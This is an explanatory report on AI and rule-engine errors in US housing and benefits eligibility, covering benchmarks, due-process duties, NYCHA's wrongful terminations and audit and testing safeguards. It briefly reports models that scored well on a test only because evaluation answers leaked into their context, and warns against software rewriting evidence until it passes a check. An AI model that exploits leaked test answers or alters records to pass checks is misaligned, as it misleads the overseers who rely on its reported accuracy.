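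A landlord who relied on that answer could have broken the law, and the family with the voucher would probably never have learned why it lost the apartment. The city left the chatbot online. In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he would shut it down to help find budget savings.

### What newer tests measure

The closest test of recent models concerns SNAP, the federal food-aid programme, which, like housing aid, combines national rules with state and local choices. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests each model on 230 questions. The model can search the web and ask a client, simulated by another language model, for more details. Each question has about seven criteria that SNAP experts validated, and a model's score is the share of all criteria that its answers meet. On October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%.

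The 77% is the share of grading criteria met, so the share of correct answers may differ. If an answer had a 77% chance of meeting each of seven criteria independently, it would meet all seven only 16% of the time. But some criteria are extras, such as a warning about theft from benefit cards, so an answer can miss one and still state the rule correctly. The grading is also imperfect, because it is done by a language model that agreed with the experts on 80.6% of a sample of 124 criteria.

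In Vals AI's June study, models did much better when they could ask questions. On average, they met 28% of the criteria with neither web search nor conversation, 33% with search alone, 53% when they could only ask questions, and 58% with both. An agency that gives a model a better search tool but no way to ask the family questions may be improving the less important part.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) includes 5,314 yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, such as whether a landlord can evict a tenant for endangering property. The questions come from *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025). The models received the relevant statutes with each question. On 78 especially hard questions, the best model scored just under 47 out of 100 on an averaged F1 score, about what guessing might give. Dou and colleagues chose those questions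 for their difficulty, so the result is not the error rate for housing questions in general.

Several published error rates no longer describe current systems:

- The Missouri scores, the St. Louis rankings and MyCity's answers come from models of 2023 and 2024.
- Zheng and colleagues' first results on the housing questions came from Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini.
- *DeonticBench* appeared in April 2026, but it tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have newer successors.

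Agencies also cannot assume that a newer model will be better at their own task. On the SNAP test, GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63%, almost ten percentage points below GPT-5.6 Sol. The kinds of mistakes models make have changed less over time than their error rates.

### A superseded rule recalled from training

If the prompt lacks the current rule, a model may supply one from its training data. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) tested this by asking Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three income limits in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, for every state and the District of Columbia. The test did not allow the models to look anything up or reason at length. They gave the right limits for pregnant women and infants in 48% to 68% of replies, but the right limit for parents in only 21% to 28%.

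Many of the wrong numbers were real limits from another year or place. Feng asked each of the 153 questions twice and counted the answers that stayed the same. Claude gave an outdated figure for the right state on 22 questions and another state's current figure on 10. GPT gave an outdated figure for the right state on 16 and another state's current figure on 25. For example, GPT gave New York's limit for infants, 405% of the federal poverty level, as New Mexico's.

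It is not always clear where a wrong number came from. Claude's 41% for parents in Oklahoma matches both Iowa's current limit and Oklahoma's own limit from 2018. Either way, the answer looks plausible to anyone who knows roughly what such limits are. Systems that look up the law should do better, but Feng's figures indicate what may happen when the look-up fails and the model answers anyway.

Suppose someone with $150,000 in savings applies for a housing voucher in January 2027. A model using the rules from before HOTMA would not treat the savings as a reason to deny admission. Under the new rules, the housing authority must reject the applicant.

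### A wrong passage retrieved

A language model that is given the law must still pick the right part of it. Dou and colleagues examined the hard questions that three leading models failed on every attempt. In housing, the models had applied the wrong rule in 94% to 97% of these cases. The length of the statutes hardly explains these errors, since those for the hard housing questions averaged 588 tokens, or around 450 words.

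Sometimes a model can't find the rule it needs. One SNAP question concerns how long unused benefits stay on a card in Missouri. Federal rules let a state count nine months from the last use of the card or from the date of each deposit. The model in the published example explained both methods and reported finding no public source that gave Missouri's choice. According to the experts, Missouri counts from the deposit. Guessing the more common method, counting from the last use, would have misled the client.

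A tenant in a building with a project-based contract could have the same problem with medical bills. The search returns the voucher chapter because its wording is closest to the question, so the model gives the new 10% threshold even though the building's owner still uses the old 3%.

### An exception missed

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) reports tests in which language models repeatedly failed on rules with nested exceptions. The researchers' company, Aethis, develops a rule engine for eligibility decisions, so they have an interest in the result. One test used an invented law that requires spacecraft crew to have 500 flight hours and a licence, unless they are aged 60 or over. The age exception does not apply to orbital missions, but crew with 1,000 hours are exempt at any age.

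In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly. In the other seven, it wrongly rejected someone who qualified in all ten runs of each case, so a majority vote over several runs would not have helped. A prompt that stressed the exemptions reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals.

By April most of these failures had disappeared and only 1.5% of the answers were wrong, although the model's name had not changed. The March test therefore no longer showed how accurate the model was. An agency may not be told when the model behind its software changes, and the next change could make some answers worse.

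The income rules have a similar chain. The exception for full-time students' wages does not cover a student who heads the household, so if a 20-year-old full-time student heads her own household and earns $9,000, all of it counts. A model that applied only the student exception would count $525.

A model can also reach the correct decision while missing an exception. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a model rejects for missing a deadline, even though a valid waiver excused the delay. The claim should have been rejected because the policy did not cover the loss. Across six models, an average of 40.2% of correct decisions came with incomplete reasons. This standard is strict because it requires every relevant condition, even when fewer would justify the result. But a tenant who is given the wrong reason may collect evidence that doesn't address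 the real one.

### Arithmetic done in prose

A model can find the right rule, use the right facts and still get the wrong total. For example, a tenant who is paid $1,150 every two weeks has 26 paydays a year and earns $29,900. A model that multiplies by 24, as if the tenant were paid twice a month, gets $27,600 and sets the rent about $57 a month too low.

Airline baggage fees are a good test of how well a model applies rules because the rules are plain but the sums are fiddly. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered *DeonticBench*'s hard baggage questions directly, it got 6% right. When it instead wrote a small program for each question, with worked examples to follow, it got 86% right. Without the examples, its programs did no better than its direct answers. On the hard tax calculations, its programs did worse than its direct answers even with examples. If a tested rule engine does the sums, the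 model doesn't have to write a new program for every case.

### A missing fact assumed

Many case files are incomplete, and the right response is then to ask for the missing facts. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether four systems do this, using 250 questions on Colorado unemployment insurance based on the state's training materials. They gave all four systems the relevant law and guidance but withheld at least one essential fact from 56% of the questions.

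On complete cases, the systems were right 84% to 90% of the time. On incomplete cases, they recognised that information was missing 15% of the time on average. The rates ranged from 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's NotebookLM to 30% for GPT 5.2. Claude declared the worker ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

Telling the models not to assume anything helped them recognise incomplete cases. With this instruction, GPT 5.2 recognised 90% of them, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68% because it held back on some it could have decided. A staged procedure that first listed the required facts reached 89% on both kinds, so the weakness is not inherent in the models. However, the researchers made the incomplete cases by deleting facts from complete ones, and real files are messier because two people may contradict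 each other or a document may be unclear.

A housing file might list two adults but contain payslips for only one. A model could approve a household that earns too much by counting the second adult's income as zero, or refuse a household that qualifies by treating the missing payslips as a sign of hidden income. The authority needs a payslip for the second adult, or a statement that they have no job.

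### A confident answer where the rule leaves discretion

More facts do not settle every case, because some rules leave the choice to an official. In the St. Louis experiments, GPT-4 at first declined to choose between households, responding that it was not qualified. The researchers repeated the prompt until it chose, and the prompt required a fixed answer format with no option for "undecided". An agency whose form also lacks that option will get a firm recommendation for every household, even when the policy doesn't provide one.

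Suppose a mother applies for public housing while her daughter is five months into a foster care stay with no end date. The daughter counts as a family member if she is away "temporarily". A model that replies "No, five months is not temporary" has invented a cut-off and presented it as the rule. It would be more useful to answer that the authority has to decide, and to ask whether a court has set a date for the girl's return.

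## What must happen before an automated finding ends someone's housing aid?

A flag or a model's recommendation cannot lawfully end a family's housing aid by itself. The housing authority must first check the information, tell the family in writing what it has decided and why, and let the family dispute the decision before someone who did not make it. New York City's housing authority recently sent termination letters to tenants whose annual papers it had failed to scan. Building managers billed some of those tenants for the full market rent.

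### Where the duties come from

The right to a hearing goes back to the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. New York City let welfare recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments, but they could appear in person only afterwards. The Court ruled that due process entitled them to a hearing first, because stopping the money during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live". Recipients must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and at the hearing they may speak, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. The person who decides must be impartial and rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing. Courts have since applied the ruling to public housing and vouchers.

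Some benefits get less protection than others. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It told courts to weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. Under that test, a system that makes many mistakes strengthens the case for more checks before aid ends.

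Under the Privacy Act, agencies that match computerised records to test eligibility for a federal benefit generally may not cut anyone's benefit because of the result until they have independently verified it. They must also tell the person what they found and wait until the response period ends, which is 30 days unless the programme sets another. To verify income, an agency must confirm the amount, whether the person could actually use the money, and when. HUD's regulations give tenants similar protection when wage and benefit data come from EIV.

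For example, if EIV still shows wages from a job a tenant has left, the authority has to look at her documents or ask the employer before it raises her rent.

Under HUD's May instructions, which CARH reproduced, if a private owner checks a SAVE flag and concludes that the tenant is ineligible, the owner must still offer an appeal and a hearing before ending or prorating the aid.

### What applicants and current participants are owed

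*Goldberg* concerned people already receiving aid. HUD's voucher regulations also protect current recipients more than applicants, who get an "informal review" instead of an "informal hearing".

| | Applicant for a voucher | Family already in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice of a denial or termination | Brief reasons and how to request a review | Brief reasons, the right to a hearing and the deadline for requesting one |
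| Who hears the case | Someone who neither made nor approved the decision, nor works under the person who did | The same |
| What the family may do | Object in writing or in person | See and copy relevant documents, bring a lawyer, present evidence and question witnesses |
| Aid in the meantime | None | Continues until the hearing, if the authority wants to end it because of something the family did or failed to do |

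An applicant who wins the review may still have paid full rent for months because of a wrongful flag. If the authority recalculates a current participant's income, the voucher hearing rule lets it charge the higher rent before the hearing, but it must still verify matched data.

A public housing tenant can usually ask for a grievance hearing and also defend an eviction case in court. Landlords must give tenants in public housing and in buildings with project-based rental assistance 30 days' notice before ending a lease for unpaid rent. In a March 13 notice, HUD (2026) indefinitely postponed a rule that would have ended this requirement.

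Disputes about immigration status follow a separate route. A family can appeal to USCIS, and the authority cannot delay, reduce or end the family's aid over immigration status during that appeal, as MALDEF, a Latino civil rights organisation, explains. The family can also ask the authority for a hearing, either after the appeal or instead of it. Under the regulations in force in early December 2026, the family has 30 days to make each request. During the hearing stage, however, the authority may hold back an applicant's aid.

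A hearing officer cannot correct a faulty federal record, so a tenant could win her hearing with a birth certificate and appear on the list again after the next match. HUD's May instructions tell tenants to contact the agency that holds the record, because SAVE cannot correct it.

The November rule revises only HUD's regulations under Section 214, which do not include the ordinary voucher rules on income disputes and failure to recertify. The rule's official abstract on NoticeWatch does not mention hearings, but HUD could not abolish them by regulation for immigration cases because Section 214 provides for them.

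The rule could still discourage families from asking for a hearing. According to the complaint by the City and County of San Francisco and other plaintiffs, the rule requires authorities to notify applicants and tenants that they must immediately report to the Department of Homeland Security any household member who is in the country unlawfully. A family with a good case might give it up to avoid drawing attention to a relative.

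### The missing papers in New York

NYCHA ended Section 8 aid for 42 households in 2024 and 836 in 2025 because they had failed to recertify. (Section 8 is the law behind vouchers and project-based aid.) The Legal Aid Society obtained the counts through a public records request, and Greg B. Smith published them in The City Reporter's *Hundreds Threatened With Eviction in Botched NYCHA Paperwork ‘Crisis’* (2026).

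The investigation concerned buildings in the Permanent Affordability Commitment Together (PACT) programme. NYCHA still owns these buildings, but private companies manage them. Section 8 pays part of the rent as long as tenants recertify every year.

Many tenants insisted that they had done so. NYCHA acknowledged a backlog in scanning the papers and said the mistakes affected only people who had used the post or walk-in centres, as older tenants often do. Managers began billing tenants for the full, unsubsidised rent. The tenants kept paying their usual share, and the difference built up as arrears.

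One tenant supposedly owed $80,000. A 63-year-old woman who lives with her son in the Penn-Wortman development allegedly owed $45,600 after trying for almost a year to sort out her case. Leslie Fields, a 69-year-old tenant leader at the Linden Houses, filed her papers repeatedly, but each time got a message saying she still had to recertify. She and her husband paid more than their normal rent before NYCHA resolved the matter, and they hope for a credit.

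The company that manages Linden and Penn-Wortman has filed more than 900 eviction cases there since 2023, almost all for unpaid rent. Nobody has established how many resulted from the missing papers, and some of the cases predate the 2025 surge in terminations. The 836 terminations may not all have been mistakes, because some of those households may have sent nothing.

NYCHA's spokesman, Andrew Sklar, said that the recertification backlog was over and that it had led to "erroneous termination warning letters being sent to some households". After lawyers and tenant groups confronted the authority, it processed the recertifications and cancelled the letters. Sklar also said NYCHA would eventually erase the false arrears, although several tenants were still being told they owed tens of thousands of dollars.

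It is unclear how many tenants formally lost their aid. In one version of the article, Smith (2026) writes that NYCHA "mistakenly cut off" the subsidies of hundreds of tenants. In the other, NYCHA "mistakenly informed" the management companies that those tenants had been cut off. BKReader's *Hundreds of NYCHA Tenants Mistakenly Get Eviction Notices* and The Real Deal's *NYCHA paperwork failures spark eviction wave* (2026), both published the day after the investigation, follow the first version, so the second is probably a later correction.

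The distinction could decide a case in housing court. Under the voucher regulations, a landlord may not end a tenancy because the housing authority has failed to pay its share of the rent. If NYCHA had sent only warnings and the aid was still legally in force, the tenants did not owe the authority's share, no matter how large the arrears on their bills were.

### What was automatic and what was not

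None of these accounts mentions artificial intelligence. They do not establish whether staff approved each letter in 2025, or whether the managers' billing software switched to the full rent automatically. But someone had to decide to take a tenant to housing court, and only a judge can order an eviction. Either of them could have asked for proof that the tenant had failed to recertify.

Private managers had already been neglecting earlier checks. In December 2024, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Housing Authority's Eviction Processes* found that PACT managers had failed to report evictions and eviction filings to NYCHA, and had failed to make the minimum required contact with tenants before evicting them. A phone call might have revealed that the tenant had already sent the papers.

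NYCHA had run into similar trouble in 2011. That February, it installed a $36 million computer system that automated annual recertification. By October, two lawsuits alleged that the system had mistakenly dropped tenants, and Representative Jerrold Nadler and nine other New York Democrats had asked NYCHA to stop the terminations, according to The Real Deal's *NYC Dems demand housing authority stop Section 8 terminations* (2011).

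The best evidence of automatic termination letters comes from 2021 and 2022, after NYCHA replaced its scanning system. THE CITY, a local news site, reported that some documents failed to load because the scanning and case management systems had inconsistent data checks. According to NYCHA's explanation in *While NYCHA stalled on fixing rent aid glitch, tenants suffered, say lawyers* (Smith, 2022), the system treated the tenants as if they had sent nothing and generated termination letters.

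### When missing data count as a tenant's failure

Voucher families must supply the information for their annual review, and a housing authority may end their aid if they don't. "Terminate if the family does not recertify" is therefore a reasonable rule, but the regulations don't require termination, and the authority can take circumstances such as illness into account.

A program can check only whether a tenant's record contains a form by the deadline, not whether the tenant posted one. The field is blank both for a tenant who sent nothing and for one whose envelope is waiting to be scanned.

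Suppose 10,000 families have to recertify and 100 of them send nothing. If staff have scanned everyone else's papers, the program sends 100 notices, and all are correct. If papers from 5% of the other 9,900 families are still waiting to be scanned, the same rule and code produce 595 notices, of which 495, or 83%, are wrong.

Sending the papers again may not help if the new copy goes into the same pile. In the earlier episode, the Rev. Roberto Feliciano of Brooklyn told THE CITY that he had recertified four or five times, by post, by fax and in person at the office. He still received a letter ending the aid that had paid part of his rent for 20 years.

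Other safeguards can fail for the same reason. NYCHA (2022) told residents that it would not start a case over unpaid rent while an interim recertification or a rent grievance was pending, unless the tenant had not responded in time to a request for documents. An unscanned response would look like no response, so the tenant would lose the protection.

A 1984 consent judgment in *Williams v. New York City Housing Authority* requires the authority to send a series of letters before it ends a family's Section 8 aid. The first is a warning, and the second gives the grounds and explains how to request a hearing. A tenant who doesn't reply then receives a notice of default. If a tenant does reply but the reply is stuck in a backlog, the tenant could lose the aid without a hearing.

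The Privacy Act's verification duty applies to information produced by matching records between agencies, so it does not cover mistakes like NYCHA's, which came from papers missing from its own system. Before sending a termination letter, an authority can still search its unscanned papers for the tenant's name and treat the recertification as "unknown" until that search is done.

### What a notice has to contain

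The family with the 18-year-old daughter should pay $1,039 a month towards its rent, but a program that counts all of her $6,000 in earnings sets the payment at $1,176. To find the mistake, her parents need to see that the program counted the full $6,000 and had no record that she was a full-time student. A letter that reads only "Your share is now $1,176 because your income has changed" would not help them find it.

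To let a family check a computed result, a notice should include:

- each amount of income and each deduction, with the person, source and period it belongs to
- the rule applied to each amount, and the date of the version used
- the steps from those amounts to the final payment
- what evidence would correct an error, where to send it and by when
- whether the current aid continues during the dispute

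HUD's voucher regulations require much less. When a housing authority recalculates a payment, it must tell the family only that they may ask for an explanation and, if they disagree, a hearing. A termination notice must state only "a brief statement of reasons," the family's right to a hearing, and the deadline for requesting one.

Before the hearing, the family may examine any of the authority's documents that are directly relevant. If the authority refuses to provide a document, it cannot use that document at the hearing. The regulations count records as documents, so a tenant could reasonably ask for the log showing when staff scanned her papers. But she has to know that the log exists, and a software vendor, rather than the authority, may hold the settings that explain a calculation.

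When the authority can't find a tenant's form, writing "You failed to recertify" leaves the tenant little to do except deny it. A more useful letter would read: "We have not found your form. We are still scanning papers that arrived in January. If you have a receipt or a copy, please send it to this address." The tenant would then know that the authority might already have the form, and staff would have a reason to look for it.

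### Can hearings correct thousands of mistakes?

The number of NYCHA Section 8 households that received wrongful termination notices is uncertain. NYCHA's preliminary count in 2022 was 2,200, while the New York Legal Assistance Group (NYLAG), which represented hundreds of tenants, says notices went to more than 30,000 participants. NYCHA sent 32,000 apology letters, but many may have gone to households that never received a wrongful notice.

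At six cases a day, one hearing officer would need 367 working days, or about a year and a half, to hear 2,200 cases. Each decision would help only one family. HUD's regulations do not require authorities to offer hearings on "class grievances", so an officer could restore a tenant's aid without considering whether the scanner had failed for everyone else.

Many families would never reach a hearing. The New York Legal Assistance Group's clients included people in their 80s and 90s and people who spoke little English. Some travelled long distances with walkers to New York City Housing Authority offices, where staff turned them away or gave them wrong information. Isaac, a 90-year-old Holocaust survivor, had filed his papers in December with help from a community centre. In March he received a termination letter, and then his landlord called to say his aid was about to end.

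A threat of legal action worked much faster. On March 28, 2022, NYLAG wrote that it was considering emergency action unless NYCHA suspended the terminations. Three days later, NYCHA Journal's *Section 8 Program Update Regarding Annual Recertifications* (2022) told tenants who had submitted their papers to disregard any notice for failure to recertify dated on or after August 1, 2021. NYCHA also suspended all such terminations, first until May and then until at least July.

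Wrongful notices had been going out for months, and tenants had told NYCHA throughout that they had sent their papers. NYCHA's lawyers and managers may have learned of the scale only in March, and the agency maintained that it had acted "immediately" upon discovering the problem and that the error had harmed nobody.

When an authority withdraws notices in bulk, families who really did not recertify keep their aid for longer. At roughly $1,200 a month for each voucher, a three-month pause costs about $3,600 per family. The authority can still end that aid later, but a family that has already lost its apartment may not get it back.

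Hearings can still help an authority notice that many cases share a cause. If hearing officers reverse ten terminations in a month because the tenants had receipts, the authority has good reason to stop sending the letters and search the backlog. In 2025, NYCHA could see a warning sign without hearing results, because its terminations for failure to recertify had risen from an average of 3.5 a month to about 70.

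## Which technical safeguards and audits reduce rule errors?

A hearing corrects one family's case after the authority has sent its decision letter. Software can stop some mistakes before the letter goes out, and an audit can find mistakes that recur across many files. Each safeguard catches only certain kinds of errors.

### Rules as code, with dates and citations

"Rules as code" means writing each legal rule in a form that a computer can run and linking it to its source text. An entry for the dependent deduction would hold the amount, the dates and authorities it applies to, and the regulation or notice that sets it. Around the end of 2026, voucher software needs three amounts for this deduction at once.

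| Review takes effect | Housing authority | Deduction per dependent |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2026 | Has not switched to HOTMA | $480 |
| December 1, 2026 | Has switched | $500 |
| January 1, 2027 | Most authorities | $525 |

A program that looks up the amount by date and authority avoids accidentally using an old figure. When a new notice arrives, staff can search for the citation to find every calculation that depends on it, including the cap on student earnings.

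A rule's effective date doesn't always determine whom it covers, because laws often let some people keep their old status for a time. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, measured the effect of one such transitional provision in Korea, where small and medium firms get tax and procurement benefits. Korea replaced its size limits in 2015 but let firms that had qualified under the old limits keep their status until March 2018. Bae wrote the law as a program and compared its answers with the status that listed firms disclosed each year. For 2015 to 2017, the program agreed with 83% to 86% of the disclosures without the transitional provision and with 89% to 90% with it. HOTMA's phased relief for medical deductions is a similar provision. A program that stored only the new 10% threshold would overcharge every couple entitled to the relief.

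A rule engine repeats any mistake made in encoding the rules. Simpson and colleagues distinguish between finding the legal text, encoding it and running the code, and they guarantee only the running. Their engine agreed with its own rule files in all 225 test scenarios, which shows that it ran the rules as written, but not that the rules were written correctly. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which presents a tool for turning policy documents into rules, warns that ambiguous language may produce incomplete or incorrect rules.

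### Can language models write the code?

Encoding hundreds of rules by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments on food aid and Medicaid that Georgetown University researchers ran between June 2024 and February 2025. They asked GPT-4o to fill in a template of rules for each of several states. The model did much better when it was given the policy documents. Without them, it got none of the income and asset limits right, but it got all of the citizenship and work requirements right, which differ less between states.

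Asking for a finished program worked less well. A short prompt produced unusable code, and a detailed one produced code that gave partly correct results. When the researchers had GPT-4o write a summary, then an outline and then the code, the program didn't run. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Bae's November 2026 experiment used newer models. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had the right provisions in its prompt, the programs it wrote gave the same answer as Bae's own program 98.9% of the time. But they matched the firms' disclosures only 89.0% of the time, about the same as Bae's program (89.1%). The model had closely reproduced Bae's reading of the law, including where that reading differed from practice.

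Misread law does not explain all of the 11% disagreement. Bae examined 60 of the disagreements, and about a third pointed to ownership rules that the program left out. Some firms may also have reported their own status wrongly. Still, a vendor that tests model-written code only against its own programmers' answers could truthfully report 99% accuracy even if the code is wrong much more than 1% of the time. Testing the code against hearing decisions and files that auditors have already corrected would be more independent.

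Language models do better at turning rules into code when the pieces are small. In Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle's *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, a model turned the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt" into code five times. A checker ran each draft against six cases that the model couldn't see. Three drafts passed at once, and the other two passed after one repair. The income rules for vouchers are far longer, though, and hidden cases can expose mistakes only in situations that someone thought to include. Model size also matters. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), smaller models solved at most a handful of tax cases when they had to encode the statute themselves.

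### A final check that can stop a result

A blocking check compares each proposed result with the encoded rules before the result takes effect, and stops any that breaks a rule. AURA's penalty is weaker because a good enough score can outweigh it. ExactEstate's *AI for Affordable Housing Compliance* (2026), a vendor's page, advertises checkpoints that block a move-in until the inspection is complete. A housing authority could likewise block every termination for failure to recertify until that month's papers have been scanned.

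A check can prevent errors only if something depends on its result. Handschuh and colleagues describe a "decorative check", which a program computes and records but never uses. It looks like a safeguard in an audit, but the decision letter goes out whatever the result.

The check can also contain mistakes. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, examined nine public tests of how well AI systems apply written policies. In one scheduling task, requests could be at most an hour apart, but the checking program allowed 24 hours. A blocking check with a similar error would let violations through, and staff would trust the results more because they had been checked.

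Several checks together produce more false alarms than one. If each of three independent checks wrongly blocks 2% of compliant files, together they block 5.9%, or about 290 of the 4,900 compliant households at an authority with 5,000 households. A family whose termination is blocked keeps its aid while someone reviews the file, but a family whose approval is blocked waits without aid, so an authority needs to set a short deadline for reviewing blocked approvals.

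### The model reads and the rule engine decides

A language model can read a payslip in almost any layout, and a rule engine can do the arithmetic the same way every time. In the Missouri intake tool, the model also applied some of the rules. A stricter design uses the model only for reading. The Dutch insolvency law system in *Machina Pauliana* (2026) does this in part. One routine uses a model to extract two dates and three yes-or-no facts, each with a written explanation, and passes them to a rule program. Three other routines use models to reason from earlier cases and pass the results to the same program.

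Handschuh and colleagues add a check on how the model reads documents. The model must return each fact with the exact words it relied on. A program then searches for those words in the document and checks whether that kind of document can establish the fact. For a tenant paid every two weeks, the model might return "$1,150" and the payslip line that shows it. If the program finds the quotation, the rule engine multiplies the amount by 26.

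This division of work is useful when there are many rules. In simulated intake interviews, the combined system decided all 770 runs correctly. A model that applied the rules itself was about as accurate in interviews of up to 48 questions, but it got only 39 of 60 right at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. On an easy review of five documents, a model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost less than half as much as the combined system. An authority may therefore not need a rule engine to sort its post, but a full income calculation is a better use for one.

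A quotation can match the document and still contain the wrong number. Suppose the payslip also shows take-home pay of $960 and the model reports that as gross pay. The figure passes the quotation test because the quoted words are in the document, and the rent comes out more than $120 a month too low. The test can also reject correct values. With a small open model that quoted badly, it cut the share of correct extractions from 60% to 45%.

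### When the software should stop and ask

A person should decide when the rule needs judgment, the sources conflict, or a necessary fact is missing. A child's open-ended stay in foster care, for example, requires judgment. Sources conflict if EIV shows wages from an employer who has written that the tenant left the job in May. A fact may be missing if a file lists two adults but contains payslips for only one.

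A program can refer such cases only if it can record something other than yes or no. Handschuh and colleagues' engine has "unknown" as a third value. It also records failed model calls, replies in the wrong format and unclear judgments separately, because each needs a different response. For example, staff can rerun a failed call, but only the family can supply a missing payslip. NYCHA's earlier system did not distinguish papers that had not been scanned from papers that had never been sent.

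The trigger for human review should be something the program can verify, such as an empty field or two different wage figures. Handschuh and colleagues advise against relying on the model's own confidence, but Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault use a score from the model. If a text scores 0.80 or less, the model rewrites it up to three times, and the case goes to a person only if the text still fails. That may suit a draft company policy, but the text in a housing file is evidence, and software that edited a tenant's statement until it passed would be falsifying the record.

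Some questions should always go to a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who say that only prescriptive rules are easy to translate into code. CLA's *AI in HUD and LIHTC* (2026) lists conclusions AI should not reach in subsidised housing, including whether an exception is justified and whether tenant data are complete. CLA sells advice on these controls, but its list matches the errors that language models make with missing facts and exceptions.

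Referring cases to a human reviewer doesn't help if nothing in the file looks doubtful. Two records may agree because a clerk copied one from the other, and the software will then find no conflict.

### A log for rebuilding the decision

Months later, an auditor or hearing officer should be able to work through a decision from the documents to the result. For that, the log needs to contain:

- the documents and database responses, with the dates they arrived
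- each fact the software used and where it found it
- the versions of the rules, the model and the model's instructions
- every intermediate amount and every check that failed
- the name of anyone who reviewed the case, what they changed and why

Handschuh and colleagues store each of the model's answers with the date, the model's name and the messages sent to it. An auditor can then repeat the calculation from the stored answers, even though a later version of the model might answer differently. When Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault's agent refers a case to a person, it prints the record but doesn't store it, so an auditor could not find out afterwards which cases it had referred.

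An agency can keep a complete log of a decision that the law doesn't support. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a test for this problem using California's food-aid programme. A language model encoded the rules with their citations, and a logic solver checked whether the agency's stated reason could justify its decision. In one case, the agency ended a household's aid because its monthly income of $2,678.41 exceeded the $2,082 limit. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

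They did the same with 50 cases from appeal records, and the solver was right 97.7% of the time. It was worse at identifying the provision involved, with F1 scores between 0.51 for income and 0.83 for citizenship. Reversing the outcome creates an obvious contradiction, so the test was probably easier than finding mistakes in real notices. And if the case record contained the wrong income, the solver could still accept the notice.

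### Test cases that expose mistakes

Most random test cases fall far from any limit, where even a faulty program is usually right. Bae's program agreed with 89.1% of disclosures overall, but only 76.8% of those for firms within 20% of their size limit.

Each limit therefore needs at least three tests. For the tax-credit apartment with a $48,000 limit, households with incomes of $47,999 and $48,000 qualify, and one with $48,001 doesn't. If a programmer wrote "below" instead of "at or below", only the $48,000 test would fail. Asset thresholds need the same tests. A program still using the 2026 threshold of $52,787 in 2027 would treat families with $50,000 and $60,000 correctly, but would make mistakes for families between the old threshold and the new one, $54,898. Dates and birthdays are limits too, so testers should try reviews that take effect on December 31 and January 1, and a child just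 before and just after turning 13.

Paired cases differ in a single fact. In one pair, the family's 18-year-old daughter earns $6,000 a year. While she is a full-time student, the family pays $1,039 a month. If she leaves school, all her wages count and the family loses the deduction for her as a dependent, so it pays $1,189. A program that added the wages but kept the deduction would arrive at $1,176. A tester who checked only that the rent went up would miss this error, so someone has to calculate both answers beforehand. Other pairs should produce the same rent, such as two cases that differ only in the family's surname.

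Testers also need to compare the steps, not just the final amount. Xiao and Cai found a reference program for a tax test that counted a dependent father twice and left out the taxpayer's own exemption. Each exemption was worth $2,000, so the total was still right. The error of leaving the daughter out of the voucher calculation cancels out in the same way.

A test's expected answers may be wrong. In another tax test, the official program ignored an instruction to enter zero if a subtraction gave a negative result. Correcting this changed 27 of the 300 answers. In a third test, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million and marked it wrong. After Xiao and Cai fixed the scoring program, the share of accepted answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. A housing authority should have one person work out the expected results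 from the regulations and another write the code.

If a model writes the code, it must not be able to see those answers. Bae discarded a first round of runs after finding the names of evaluation files in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, models that weren't given the law still named the correct size limit every time. After Bae isolated them from the files, they named it 60% of the time.

After every rule change, staff should list the results that ought to change, then run all the old cases again. When the dependent deduction rises to $525, for example, reviews effective in January should change and those effective in December should not. Any other difference is either a new error or a consequence that nobody expected. Software that contains a language model needs the same rerun whenever the model changes, and at regular intervals in case the vendor changes it without notice.

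### How many files must an audit check?

Audits check real decisions rather than the invented cases used in tests. If the true error rate is *p* and an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen files, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an error rate of 11.3% and 25 files, that chance is 5%. So an auditor who finds no errors in 25 files can rule out error rates above about 11% at 95% confidence, but can't rule out lower ones.

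| Files checked, all correct | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of files gives a quick approximation of the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault's agent sorted all 15 of its test texts correctly, but even if those texts had been a random sample, its error rate could be as high as 18% (the approximation gives 20%).

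Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 files without an error. If the auditor finds one error, the sample must grow to 473 files with no further errors to support the same conclusion. The auditor must also count every file drawn. If the software crashed on 20 of 300 files and the auditor dropped them, a report of "280 out of 280 correct" would hide the failures. Xiao and Cai found this fault in one test's official scoring program, which left unanswered questions out of the total.

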